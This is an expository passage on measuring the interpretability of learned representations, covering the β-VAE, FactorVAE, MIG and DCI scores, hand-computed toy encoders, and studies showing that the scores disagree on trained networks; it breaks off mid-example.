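# Measuring how interpretable a representation is: disentanglement scores and tests with people

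## What it means for a representation to be interpretable

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called its *representation* of the input, and computes its output from that list. Researchers who want to understand a network would like these numbers to mean something to a person. For example, one number might track an object's size and another its position. Researchers can measure this in two ways. They can compare the numbers with known properties of the data and compute a *disentanglement score*, or they can give people a task, such as predicting what the network will do with a new input, and record how well they do. Scores cost less than tests with people, so it matters whether a high score goes with human understanding.

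### Shapes, factors and dimensions

*dSprites*, a dataset of simple images by Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017), is enough to introduce the vocabulary. It contains 737,280 images of 64 by 64 pixels, each showing one white shape on a black background. The shape is a square, an ellipse or a heart, and it comes in 6 sizes, 40 rotations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions. Every combination occurs exactly once (3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280).

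Shape, size, rotation and the two positions are the *factors of variation*, the properties in which the data differ. Anyone who knows these five values can redraw all 4,096 pixels of the picture exactly. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) suggests pose, content, location of objects and lighting as factors for natural images, but nobody has recorded their values for most photographs.

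Suppose a network compresses each picture into ten numbers. Those ten numbers are the representation, and each slot is a *latent dimension*. If the representation is *disentangled*, each dimension carries information about only one factor. Moving the heart to the right then changes one number and leaves the other nine the same. In an entangled representation, the same move might change six numbers, all of which also change when the heart grows or turns.

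Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2016), in *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning*, trained a ten-dimensional network of this sort on the same kind of images. In their best-known example, one dimension tracked horizontal position, another vertical position and a third size. Two more tracked rotation, behaving roughly like the sine and cosine of the angle. The other five carried almost no information, and no dimension represented shape.

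The rotation pair shows that "tidy" can mean more than one thing. Each of the two dimensions encodes rotation and little else, so disentanglement is high. But *completeness*, the degree to which each factor is encoded in only one dimension, is lower because rotation takes up two. A third property, *informativeness*, is how well the factors can be recovered from all the dimensions together, regardless of how the factors are mixed among them.

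### The models that produce representations

An *autoencoder* is a pair of networks trained together. The encoder turns an input $x$ into a representation $z$, the decoder turns $z$ back into a copy $\hat{x}$, and training reduces the squared difference $\|\hat{x}-x\|^2$. When $z$ has far fewer numbers than $x$, the pair has to compress the input. But the loss doesn't reward giving each dimension of $z$ a separate meaning. If the numbers in $z$ are mixed together in a reversible way and the decoder undoes the mixing, the copy is just as good. Autoencoders therefore have a reputation for uninterpretable representations, and Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) used them as the entangled case in their comparisons in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*.

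The *variational autoencoder* (VAE), which Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, has a different kind of encoder. For each dimension it puts out a mean and a spread, in other words a bell curve of possible values, and the decoder works from a random draw. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - D_{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)).$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of the input. The second is a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's bell curves $q(z|x)$ depart from a standard one, $p(z)$, with mean 0 and variance 1. A dimension whose curve is the standard one for every input carries no information about the input, so the penalty discourages the encoder from passing information to the decoder.

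The β-VAE of Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, raises the charge. Its loss is the same except that a number β multiplies the penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \beta\, D_{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)).$$

With β = 1 this is the ordinary VAE. Disentangling usually requires a β above 1, which tends to make the copy blurrier. The disentangled ten-dimensional network described above had β = 4, and its entangled counterpart had β = 0.

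*Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) offers a hypothesis for why a higher penalty on transmitted information might line dimensions up with factors. It treats each dimension as a noisy channel. When capacity is scarce, transmitting position helps most, because a shape drawn a few pixels off ruins the match with the original. Size helps next most, then shape and rotation. Different factors therefore call for different precision. The encoder can set precision only dimension by dimension, so it gives position more precision than size by putting the two in separate dimensions. On a toy dataset of a blob that varied only in its two coordinates, an ordinary VAE spread the coordinates over four dimensions and a β-VAE used two.

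A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) addresses a different difficulty, which arises inside large language models. Single neurons there often respond to unrelated things. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of one neuron that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The common explanation is *superposition*: the network encodes more properties than it has neurons, each property as a combination of several neurons. An SAE takes the network's activations as its input and rewrites them as a longer list in which only a few entries are nonzero at a time. Its loss adds to the copying error a penalty on the total size of the entries:

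$$\|z-\hat{z}\|^2 + \alpha\,\|h(z)\|_1,$$

where $z$ is now the activations and $h(z)$ the long list. A larger α gives a sparser list and a worse copy. Some versions drop the penalty and simply keep the K largest entries. In work that Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* describes, researchers split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 entries this way.

Researchers call each such entry a *feature*, and use the same word for a plain neuron when they try to understand it as a single unit. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, count a feature as interpretable when its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. The feature need not come from an SAE. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons in a language model's feed-forward layers are as sparse a set of units as SAE features, which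 makes neurons candidates for interpretation again.

### The assumption behind disentanglement scores

The β-VAE score, the mutual information gap (MIG) and DCI recur in this literature. They are calculated differently, but all compare the latent dimensions with the true factors. This is easy for the shape images because their factors are recorded. Treating the scores as measures of *interpretability* also requires assuming that people can understand a representation whose dimensions match the true factors.

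When Higgins and colleagues proposed the β-VAE score, they explicitly assumed that the factors behind the data are interpretable, and they took the success of a very simple classifier as a sign that the representation was too. *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA* (2026) still starts from the premise that disentangled representations are interpretable "because each component corresponds to a distinct property of the data". *Representation Learning* (2012), an earlier review that later work on disentanglement keeps citing, instead argues for disentangling because separating the factors while discarding little information makes for robust inputs to many tasks. That can be true even if people can't interpret the representation.

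The assumption is plausible and may well hold for the shape images, but position can be described in more than one way. The dataset records it as left–right and up–down coordinates, though distance from the centre and compass bearing would describe the same pictures just as completely. A representation that matched the second description would score poorly against the first. In their 2016 experiment, Higgins and colleagues found that the position dimensions did line up with the horizontal and vertical axes. They added that such alignment with human intuition was very common in their experience but "not guaranteed".

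A dimension could also encode only size but assign the six sizes to numbers in a scrambled order. A score that measures only information would not penalize this. A person who steadily increased the dimension's value would see the heart grow, shrink and grow again, and might reasonably give up trying to work out what the dimension controls.

Interpretability also depends on the person. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, observe that the notion "intraepithelial" may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but meaningless to the patient. They argue that disentanglement alone cannot make a representation interpretable, because its dimensions must also align with concepts its user already has. A score that compares dimensions only with the dataset's own factors cannot measure this alignment.

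For years there was little evidence of how much these worries matter in practice. Ross and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they knew of no work comparing disentanglement scores with human notions of understandability. According to *Are Representation Disentanglement and Interpretability Linked in Recommendation Models?* (2025), earlier support for a link between disentanglement and interpretability in recommender systems was qualitative. The scores also need known factors, which in practice mostly means synthetic data, while the representations that people most want to understand come from data whose factors nobody knows.

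### Proxies, simplified tasks and real tasks

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call a system interpretable to the extent that it can be explained to people in terms they understand. They sort methods for evaluating interpretability by how close each comes to real use.

- **Functionally grounded** evaluation involves no people. The researcher picks some formal property as a *proxy*, a quantity measured in place of the one that matters because it is easier to obtain, and works with that. Sparsity is a common choice.
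- **Human-grounded** evaluation puts people in front of a simplified task. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, or predict a model's output. Lay people will do, which keeps the cost down and the numbers up.
- **Application-grounded** evaluation uses the real task and the people who do it. If the system is supposed to help doctors diagnose a disease, then doctors diagnose with it, and the researcher checks whether they do better. A useful baseline here is how much explanations written by other humans help.

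Disentanglement scores are formal proxies for interpretability. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider a proxy most appropriate once someone has validated it, for example in experiments with people, though they also allow proxies for immature methods and where experiments would be unethical. Ross and colleagues could not find such validation for disentanglement.

Ross and colleagues argue that, at least in research settings, the real task should not be the gold standard for judging other tests of interpretability. Their reasons are that performance on a downstream task has no explicit correspondence to understanding, and that researchers seldom have access to the true task anyway. Researchers use a stand-in for it, so they learn only whether one proxy predicts another. Ross and colleagues instead propose building one model that is understandable by construction and another that is not, then checking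 which tests can tell the two apart. This is sensible, but it works only where everyone can agree beforehand on which model is the understandable one.

### Forward and counterfactual simulation

Two of the simplified tasks on Doshi-Velez and Kim's list have become standard. In *forward simulation*, a person sees an input, usually with some explanation of the model, and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is right. For example, if a shape classifier makes mistakes on small shapes and will label a tiny ellipse "square", the correct prediction is "square".

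In the original form of *counterfactual simulation*, the participant sees the tiny ellipse and the classifier's answer, "square", and has to say what must change for the answer to become "ellipse". ("Make it bigger" would be a good reply.) Later studies use the same name for a task in which the experimenter enlarges the ellipse and the participant predicts the classifier's new answer. The later form is easier to mark, because a prediction is either right or wrong, whereas many different changes might produce the desired output. It is also less demanding, because the participant no longer has to come up with the change.

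### Three senses of "useful to people"

Both simulation tasks are about predicting what the model does, and the same idea applies to a representation. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, treat a latent variable as interpretable if a human could predict how changing it would affect the input. In their illustration, switching entry 42 from 0 to 1 makes an elephant appear in the scene.

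A person may instead want **control through the dimensions**, which means being able to change them to get a desired result. In the *interactive reconstruction* task of Ross and colleagues, participants adjust controls for the latent dimensions until the generated example matches a target. The researchers expected people who understood the dimensions to do this faster and more reliably, but they also expected that people could finish without understanding them. With live feedback, someone can move a slider, see whether the match improves, and adjust again, even if they can't predict what each change will do. A user may also know exactly what every dimension does but have no way to turn the heart, because the representation doesn't encode rotation.

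In the remaining sense, an interpretable representation helps someone **do a real job better**, as when a doctor misses fewer diagnoses or an auditor catches more of a system's errors. Whether it helps depends heavily on the job. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs can lag behind simple methods such as prompting when the user already knows which concept to detect or steer, but are especially powerful for discovering concepts nobody had specified, such as what makes readers click on a headline. People also have to use the information they are given. Ross and colleagues point to two studies in which interpretability tools led to different outcomes in think-aloud sessions, where participants must engage with the display, than in practice, where people can easily ignore it.

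## Computing the β-VAE score, MIG and DCI

The β-VAE score, MIG and DCI all require a trained encoder, a set of inputs, and the true factor values for every input. None of them uses the decoder. They process the encoder's output so differently that one encoder can get a perfect result on one score and a zero on another.

### What to have ready

The encoder should be fully trained and fixed before scoring. With a VAE, one can score either the encoder's means or random draws from its distribution. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, score the means. They also released disentanglement_lib, a widely used software library for these scores. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, introduced MIG and computed it on random draws. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced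 representations* (2026) scores both for the same networks and gets lower MIG values from the draws because they are noisy. The mean is a sensible default because it is what researchers usually call "the representation".

The labels are harder to get. Every input needs a value for each of the $K$ factors, and the factors should vary independently. Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Disentanglement*, give the example of fruit, where colour depends on the type of fruit. A dimension that encodes only the type will then also carry information about colour, which lowers its score. dSprites avoids this problem because every combination of factor values occurs exactly once. Scores also depend on which factors are included. Chen and colleagues left out shape when they computed MIG on dSprites and treated it as noise, so their scores cover four factors and aren't comparable with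 scores that cover all five.

A common sample size is about 10,000 labelled inputs. The β-VAE and FactorVAE scores also need many inputs that agree on one chosen factor while the others vary. Higgins and colleagues assume a simulator that can generate such inputs on demand. With dSprites, one can look them up. A fixed collection of labelled photographs may contain too few of them, in which case MIG and DCI are more practical because they work on any labelled sample.

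### Two encoders small enough to score by hand

This example uses a dataset of pictures with only two factors, shape and size. Shape is 0 for a square and 1 for an ellipse, and size is 0 for small and 1 for large. The four combinations are equally common. Two encoders each turn a picture into three numbers.

- Encoder A puts out (shape, shape, size). A large square becomes (0, 0, 1).
- Encoder B puts out (2 × shape + size, noise, noise). Its first number is 0 for a small square, 1 for a large square, 2 for a small ellipse and 3 for a large ellipse. The other two numbers have nothing to do with the picture.

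Both encoders preserve shape and size perfectly. A is disentangled because each of its dimensions encodes only one factor, but it is not complete because shape takes up two dimensions. B is complete but fully entangled.

### The β-VAE score

If a dimension encodes size, it should not change between two pictures of objects that are the same size. To compute the β-VAE score, the experimenter fixes one factor, such as size, across pairs of pictures. The score measures how well a simple classifier can identify the fixed factor from the dimensions that stay the same.

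1. Pick one of the $K$ factors at random. Call it $k$.
2. Draw $L$ pairs of inputs. The two inputs in a pair share the same value of factor $k$, and everything else about them is random.
3. Encode all of them. For pair $l$ this gives two representations, $z_l^{(1)}$ and $z_l^{(2)}$.
4. Take the absolute difference in every dimension and average over the pairs:
$$\bar{\Delta} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left|z_l^{(1)} - z_l^{(2)}\right|.$$
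The result is a list with one number per dimension. Together with the label $k$ it makes a single data point.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 to build a training set and a test set. Locatello and colleagues use 64 pairs per point, 10,000 training points and 5,000 test points.
6. Train a linear classifier to predict $k$ from $\bar{\Delta}$. Its accuracy on the test points is the score.

Higgins and colleagues take differences so that the classifier's inputs depend less on which images are drawn. They keep the classifier linear so that it cannot do any disentangling itself.

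For encoder A, fixing shape gives averages near (0, 0, 0.5), because the two shape dimensions never differ within a pair and the sizes differ in about half of the pairs. Fixing size gives averages near (0.5, 0.5, 0). A linear classifier can separate these two sets of averages, so A scores 1.

Encoder B scores 0.996 despite being entangled, because the classifier can tell which factor is fixed from the encoder's one useful dimension. With shape fixed, that dimension differs by 0 or 1 within a pair, and the average difference is about 0.5. With size fixed, it differs by 0 or 2, and the average is about 1. With 64 pairs per point, a threshold near two thirds separates the two cases with an error rate of about 0.4%. Without the averaging, using a single pair per point, both encoders would score 0.75, because half of all pairs also agree on the free factor and so don't show which factor was fixed.

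### The FactorVAE correction

Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, found several weaknesses in the β-VAE score. It depends on how one trains the classifier, and in their tests it kept rising with more training iterations. A linear classifier can also combine dimensions, so a representation can score well even if a factor has no dimension of its own. Their main objection was that a network can fail to disentangle one factor, or leave it out entirely, and still get a perfect score.

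An example with two factors shows this. Suppose an encoder has one dimension, which encodes shape and ignores size. Fixing shape gives an average difference of 0, and fixing size gives about 0.5. The classifier learns to predict size whenever the difference is above 0, and it is nearly always right. Kim and Mnih show a trained β-VAE that used three dimensions for the two positions and size, ignored rotation, and still scored 100% on those four factors.

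The replacement, usually called the FactorVAE score after the model in the same paper, gives the classifier only the index of the dimension that varied least.

1. Encode a large random sample and record the standard deviation $s_j$ of each dimension $j$. Discard dimensions that barely vary. Locatello and colleagues drop those with a variance below 0.05.
2. Pick a factor $k$, fix it at a random value, and encode a batch of $L$ inputs that share this value.
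3. Compute each remaining dimension's variance within the batch, relative to its overall variance, and find the dimension where this is smallest:
$$j^* = \arg\min_j \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{batch}}(z_j)}{s_j^2}.$$
4. Record the pair $(j^*, k)$ as one vote. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several hundred times or more.
5. Count the votes in a matrix, where $V_{jk}$ is the number of times dimension $j$ varied least in a batch that shared factor $k$. The classifier assigns to each dimension the factor with the most votes, $C(j) = \arg\max_k V_{jk}$.
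6. Collect a fresh set of votes. The score is the proportion for which $C(j^*) = k$.

The division in step 3 prevents a dimension from being chosen merely because its values are small. The score requires counting votes but no training, and Kim and Mnih report that an evaluation took a few seconds on one GPU, compared with about 30 minutes for the β-VAE score. They used 800 votes and batches of 100. *Hyperprior Induced Unsupervised Disentanglement of Latent Representations* (2018) uses batches of 200, with 800 votes to build the matrix and another 800 to test it.

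Encoder A gets 1 again, so the duplicate dimension doesn't lower its score. With shape fixed, the first two dimensions both have zero variance, and the vote goes to shape whichever one is chosen. With size fixed, the third dimension is chosen.

B scores much worse. Its first dimension has an overall variance of 1.25, which falls to 0.25 with shape fixed and to 1 with size fixed, so the relative variances are 0.2 and 0.8. The relative variances of the noise dimensions stay at about 1 in both cases. The first dimension therefore has the lowest relative variance whichever factor the experimenter fixes, so the classifier gives the same answer every time and the score is about 0.5.

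That figure assumes large batches, or that step 1 has removed the noise dimensions. Step 1 usually does remove them in a trained VAE, since the mean of an unused dimension is nearly constant. If Gaussian noise dimensions remain and the batches have only 64 inputs, a noise dimension will sometimes drop below 0.8 by chance. This happens only with size fixed, so the classifier learns to treat it as a sign of size, and B's score rises to about 0.62.

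With two factors, guessing would achieve an accuracy of 0.5. With $K$ factors, guessing gets $1/K$ on both the β-VAE and the FactorVAE score, so 0.5 would be respectable with ten factors. Carbonneau and colleagues suggest using this floor to rescale the result, for example as $(\text{accuracy} - 1/K)/(1 - 1/K)$, which gives B a score of 0.

### Mutual information gap

MIG needs neither matched inputs nor a classifier. It uses *mutual information*, which is the amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

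$$I(z_j; v_k) = H(v_k) - H(v_k \mid z_j).$$

Here $v_k$ is a factor, $H(v_k)$ is its entropy (how uncertain its value is, in bits) and $H(v_k \mid z_j)$ is the uncertainty that remains once we know dimension $z_j$. In the two-factor dataset, shape has an entropy of 1 bit, so a dimension that completely reveals the shape has 1 bit of mutual information with it, and an unrelated dimension has 0.

1. Encode about 10,000 labelled inputs.
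2. Cut the range of each dimension into bins. disentanglement_lib uses 20 bins of equal width between the smallest and the largest value, as *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (2020) describes.
3. For every dimension and factor, count how often each bin $a$ occurs together with each factor value $b$, turn the counts into proportions $P$, and compute
$$I(z_j; v_k) = \sum_{a,b} P(a,b)\,\log_2\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}.$$
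4. For each factor, find the two dimensions with the most information about it. Call the higher value $I_k^{\text{top}}$ and the runner-up's $I_k^{\text{next}}$, and divide the gap between them by the factor's entropy:
$$g_k = \frac{I_k^{\text{top}} - I_k^{\text{next}}}{H(v_k)}.$$
5. Average over the factors:
$$\mathrm{MIG} = \frac{g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_K}{K}.$$

Chen and colleagues considered averaging the highest values without the subtraction, but kept it to guard against two problems. If someone rotates a tidy representation so that each dimension mixes factors, several dimensions will carry a fair amount of information about the same factor, and the gap will shrink. The gap also shrinks when one dimension repeats what another encodes.

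Dividing by entropy puts factors with different numbers of values on the same scale. In dSprites, rotation has 40 equally common values and an entropy of 5.3 bits, whereas shape has 3 values and 1.6 bits. Without the division, rotation could count for more than three times as much as shape. *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations* (Do and Tran, 2019) points out that the division also favours imbalanced factors. If 99% of inputs share one value of a binary factor, its entropy is only 0.08 bits, so a gap of 0.04 bits gives a score of 0.5 on that factor.

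In encoder A, the first two dimensions each carry 1 bit about shape, so the gap for shape is 0. The third dimension carries 1 bit about size and the others carry none, so the gap for size is 1. A's MIG is the average of the two gaps, 0.5. In encoder B, the first dimension carries 1 bit about shape and 1 bit about size, and the noise dimensions carry nothing. Both gaps are therefore 1, which gives B a perfect MIG of 1.

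It gets one because the formula checks whether a single dimension stands out for each factor, but not whether the same dimension stands out for every factor. MIG is therefore closer to a measure of completeness, although Chen and colleagues introduced it as a measure of disentanglement. Trained networks can behave like B. *FAVAE* (2019) reports that on simple data, where one dimension was enough to reconstruct the input, a large β gathered all the factors into that dimension and MIG became large. The researchers excluded such cases from their results.

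Some variants address this. Do and Tran's JEMMIG adds a term for any other information in the winning dimension. Lower values are better, so A, at 0.5, ranks ahead of B, at 1. Carbonneau and colleagues also describe MIG-sup, which instead takes the gap between the two factors that a dimension carries most information about. A scores 1 and B scores 0. MIG-sup needs only the mutual information from step 3 and the factor entropies, so it is worth computing alongside MIG.

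### DCI: disentanglement, completeness and informativeness

In *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, Eastwood and Williams (2018) report separate scores for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. They train predictors to recover the factors from the representation, then examine which dimensions the predictors relied on.

1. Split the labelled inputs into a training set and a test set, for example 10,000 and 5,000.
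2. For each factor, train a predictor that takes all $d$ dimensions and estimates the factor's value. Eastwood and Williams tried a lasso, which is a linear regression with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero, and a random forest, which averages many decision trees.
3. Fill in an importance matrix $R$, where $R_{jk}$ is how much dimension $j$ contributed to predicting factor $k$. For a lasso, this is the size of the weight, after giving all inputs and targets the same scale. For a forest, Eastwood and Williams use the share of splits made on that dimension.
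4. For disentanglement, divide each row of $R$ by its sum, so that $P_{jk} = R_{jk}/\sum_{k'}R_{jk'}$, and compute one minus the row's entropy, with logarithms to base $K$:
$$D_j = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{K}P_{jk}\log_K P_{jk}.$$
This is 1 if dimension $j$ matters for only one factor, and 0 if it matters equally for all of them.
5. Average the $D_j$, weighting each by its dimension's share of the total importance:
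$$D = \sum_j \rho_j D_j, \qquad \rho_j = \frac{\sum_k R_{jk}}{\sum_{j',k}R_{j'k}}.$$
Dimensions that no predictor uses then have no effect on the result.
6. For completeness, do the same with the columns. Divide each by its sum, so that $\tilde{P}_{jk} = R_{jk}/\sum_{j'}R_{j'k}$, and compute
$$C_k = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{d}\tilde{P}_{jk}\log_d \tilde{P}_{jk}.$$
The logarithm is now to base $d$, because the importance is spread over dimensions. Average over the factors.
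7. For informativeness, measure the predictors' error on the test set.

If the predictor for shape relies equally on A's two copies, the importance matrices are

$$R_A = \begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 0\\ 0.5 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad R_B = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix},$$

with a row for each dimension and columns for shape and size.

Each row of $R_A$ has a single nonzero entry, so every $D_j$ is 1 and so is their weighted average. The shape column is spread evenly over two of the three dimensions, so its entropy is $\log_3 2 \approx 0.63$ and its completeness is $C = 0.37$. The size column has all its weight in one dimension, so its completeness is 1. The average completeness is 0.68.

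Only the top row of $R_B$ counts toward disentanglement, because the other rows have zero weight. That row splits its importance evenly between two factors, so its entropy to base 2 is 1 and disentanglement is 0. Each column has all its importance in one row, so completeness is 1.

A reasonably flexible predictor, such as a decision tree, recovers both factors without error from either encoder. A linear predictor does so only for A. As B's first dimension goes from 0 to 3, size goes 0, 1, 0, 1, and the best straight line accounts for only 20% of the variance in size, compared with 80% for shape. Informativeness therefore depends on the predictor as well as the representation.

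Eastwood and Williams report DCI's informativeness as an error, so lower is better, while Carbonneau and colleagues rescale it so that 1 is best. Locatello and colleagues store the matrix with factors in the rows and dimensions in the columns, so applying the formulas above unchanged swaps disentanglement and completeness. Completeness also depends on the total number of dimensions. Adding seven unused dimensions to A changes the base of the logarithm from 3 to 10, which raises completeness from 0.68 to 0.85 even though the encoder stores shape and size exactly as before.

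### The results side by side

| Score | Encoder A (shape, shape, size) | Encoder B (2 × shape + size, noise, noise) |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE score, 64 pairs per point | 1 | 0.996 |
| FactorVAE score | 1 | about 0.5 (chance) |
| MIG | 0.5 | 1 |
| DCI disentanglement | 1 | 0 |
| DCI completeness | 0.68 | 1 |
| DCI prediction error, decision trees | 0 | 0 |

A's MIG of 0.5 is the average of 0 for shape and 1 for size, so it describes neither factor well. Carbonneau and colleagues advise measuring each factor separately for this sort of reason. Reporting the full matrix of importances or mutual information is better still, because a reader would see the problem immediately in $R_B$. Trained networks rarely give such clean matrices, and the scores can disagree on them too.

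### Settings that change the result

The binned version of MIG has a setting to tune, the number of bins, although Chen and colleagues presented MIG as having none. Using two bins instead of twenty for B's first dimension puts codes 0 and 1 in one bin and 2 and 3 in the other. The bins still identify shape but carry no information about size, so B's MIG drops from 1 to 0.5, the same as A's. Outliers can cause a similar loss of information. With twenty equal bins, a single value of 100 would make each bin 5 wide, and all four of B's codes would fall into the lowest one.

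Twenty equal-width bins is a reasonable default, provided you look at a histogram of each dimension beforehand and check that the models rank the same with 10 or 40. Published bin counts vary. *Disentangling Learning Representations with Density Estimation* (2023) uses 20 bins for dSprites and 50 for another dataset, so its MIG values for the two datasets come from different settings.

For DCI, the type of predictor matters most. A lasso can predict shape from only one of A's two copies. When Carbonneau and colleagues tested representations that stored every factor twice, the lasso version of DCI gave a completeness of 1. The random forest version gave 0.7, close to the 0.67 that the formula gives when importance is split evenly between two of eight dimensions. A lasso would also score B slightly too high. B's first dimension is a better linear predictor of shape than of size, so with a light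 penalty its importances for the two are about 0.89 and 0.45 instead of equal, and disentanglement is 0.08 instead of 0.

The choice of predictor also changes the scores of trained networks. In Eastwood and Williams's comparison, an ordinary VAE had a disentanglement score of 0.67 with the lasso and 0.86 with the random forest, while a β-VAE scored 0.66 and 0.90. The ranking of the two models reversed, though the lasso gap of 0.01 is too small to mean much. Carbonneau and colleagues recommend using the random forest and tuning its settings by cross-validation, because an overfitted forest makes disentanglement and completeness look lower than they are. The forest was also by far the slowest method they tried.

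Small samples distort MIG because a noise dimension appears to carry information by chance. With 100 inputs spread evenly over 20 bins, each bin holds about five, and a noise dimension appears to carry about 0.17 bits of information about a binary factor. That error alone would lower B's MIG to about 0.8. With 10,000 inputs, the error is around 0.001 bits. Carbonneau and colleagues found that 1,000 inputs gave a fair estimate for most scores, though forests needed more data than lassos. A comfortable default is 10,000 inputs, plus 5,000 held out for the scores that require training a model. Repeating the calculation on a few random subsets shows how much the result varies by chance.

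The β-VAE score depends on $L$, the number of pairs per point. When Chen and colleagues computed the score for 20 trained VAEs, increasing $L$ raised the scores, moved them closer together and changed the ranking of the models. They found small values of $L$ the most informative. Using 64 pairs makes results comparable with those of Locatello and colleagues, but models can be compared fairly only if $L$ is the same for all of them.

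Whatever the settings, none of these scores measures whether a person would find A or B easier to use. Do and Tran point out that dimensions can be informative and independent without being interpretable to people. If a person had a slider for each dimension, B might well be easier, because one slider runs through small square, large square, small ellipse and large ellipse, and two others do nothing. With A, moving only one of the two shape sliders gives the decoder a combination that no picture ever produced, and the result could be anything. But B's scheme would become hopeless if shape and size had forty values each.

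## Judging a score when the scores disagree

Encoders A and B are toy examples. To interpret a published MIG or DCI score, a reader needs to know whether the scores also disagree in this way on trained networks. It hardly matters which score a paper reports if such disagreement is rare, but if it is common, a high score may only reflect the researchers' choice of a flattering metric and is then weak evidence that a person could understand the representation.

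### How well the scores agree on trained networks

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 14,000 networks, each with ten latent dimensions. They used six kinds of VAE, six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds on each of eight datasets. They then computed seven scores and compared the rankings.

Most of the scores ranked the networks in much the same order on dSprites and on two harder versions of it, one with coloured shapes and one with the shapes set against patches of Munch's *The Scream*. The scores agreed only mildly on the other five datasets, which include images of cars, toys and a robot arm. The β-VAE score agreed most closely with the FactorVAE score, and MIG agreed most closely with DCI disentanglement.

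In the same study, the researchers also tested how this affects choosing a model. They picked the training settings that scored best on one random seed, then checked how often those settings did at least as well as a randomly chosen model on another seed. They did so 81.9% of the time when judged by the same score on the same dataset, 62.1% when judged by a different score, and 52.7% when both the score and the dataset were different, which is barely better than chance.

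Carbonneau and colleagues ran a smaller version of this test on the car and toy images, using 36 β-VAEs that differed in β and in the number of dimensions. The scores' rankings of the models often agreed only weakly, and some pairs of scores ranked the models in roughly opposite orders. Two people tuning the same model could end up with different networks even if both chose scores meant to measure the same property.

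Scores also depend heavily on the random seed. In Locatello and colleagues' data, the kind of VAE explained 37% of the variation in scores on average, and the kind of VAE and the penalty strength together explained 59%. The seed accounted for the rest. If a paper trains one network per method and reports a small improvement, that improvement may be due only to the seed.

### Two networks that look alike

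Researchers usually inspect a network by eye using a *latent traversal*, in which they change one dimension in steps, hold the others fixed, and look at the images the decoder produces. Locatello and colleagues show traversals for a FactorVAE and a DIP-VAE-I trained on Shapes3D, a dataset of simple coloured objects in a room. Both networks are VAEs with extra penalties meant to keep the dimensions independent.

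The two look about equally disentangled. If anything the DIP-VAE-I looks tidier, because one of the FactorVAE's dimensions also changes the object's shape a little when it shouldn't. Yet the scores are far apart, and in opposite directions:

| Network | MIG | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| DIP-VAE-I | 0.33 | 0.94 |

The FactorVAE scores twice as high as the DIP-VAE-I on MIG but lower on DCI disentanglement, so a paper that reported only one of these scores could make either model look better.

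The DIP-VAE-I's scores would fit a network that, like encoder A, stores some factors in several dimensions, each holding only one factor. This lowers MIG but not DCI disentanglement. In an artificial example from Carbonneau and colleagues, an encoder that stored each of four angles as a sine and a cosine had a MIG of 0 and a DCI disentanglement of 1, computed with a random forest.

A low MIG on its own is poor evidence that people would struggle with a representation, because having two sliders for rotation would probably inconvenience a person rather than confuse them. Carbonneau and colleagues likewise consider disentanglement more important in practice than completeness. Many of the things people care about, such as colour or the sound of someone's voice, don't fit on a single scale.

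### Where the disagreement comes from

To compute MIG or DCI, a researcher first estimates a matrix of how strongly each dimension relates to each factor, then reduces the matrix to one number. Locatello and colleagues separated these steps by applying each score's formula to every score's matrix.

When they held the matrix fixed, MIG and DCI completeness ranked the networks very similarly, and DCI disentanglement agreed with them less, which confirms that the formulas measure different things. The ordinary versions of MIG and DCI disentanglement still agree as well as they do apparently because the VAEs in the study mostly learned either a one-to-one arrangement, which scores well on both, or a thorough mixture, which scores badly on both. The agreement is therefore partly due to these VAEs and may not carry over to other kinds of network.

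When Locatello and colleagues kept the formula fixed and changed the matrix, the rankings also changed, by an amount that depended on the dataset. They tried importances from boosted decision trees, mutual information, and the accuracy of a linear classifier given one dimension at a time. For one well-disentangled network on Shapes3D, the most entangled factors were the object's colour and size when measured by tree importances, but the viewing angle and wall colour when measured by mutual information. A warning to users about a confusing slider would therefore depend on the matrix. Locatello and colleagues recommend the DCI formula, ideally with both the tree and mutual information matrices.

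### A perfect score with nine factors missing

When scores disagree about a trained network, it is hard to tell which one is wrong, because nobody knows exactly how the network encodes the factors. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, avoided this problem by defining encoders with formulas and scoring those. They found that DCI disentanglement can be perfect even when an encoder has lost nine of ten factors.

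Suppose the data have ten independent factors and the encoder has one dimension, which encodes size and nothing else.

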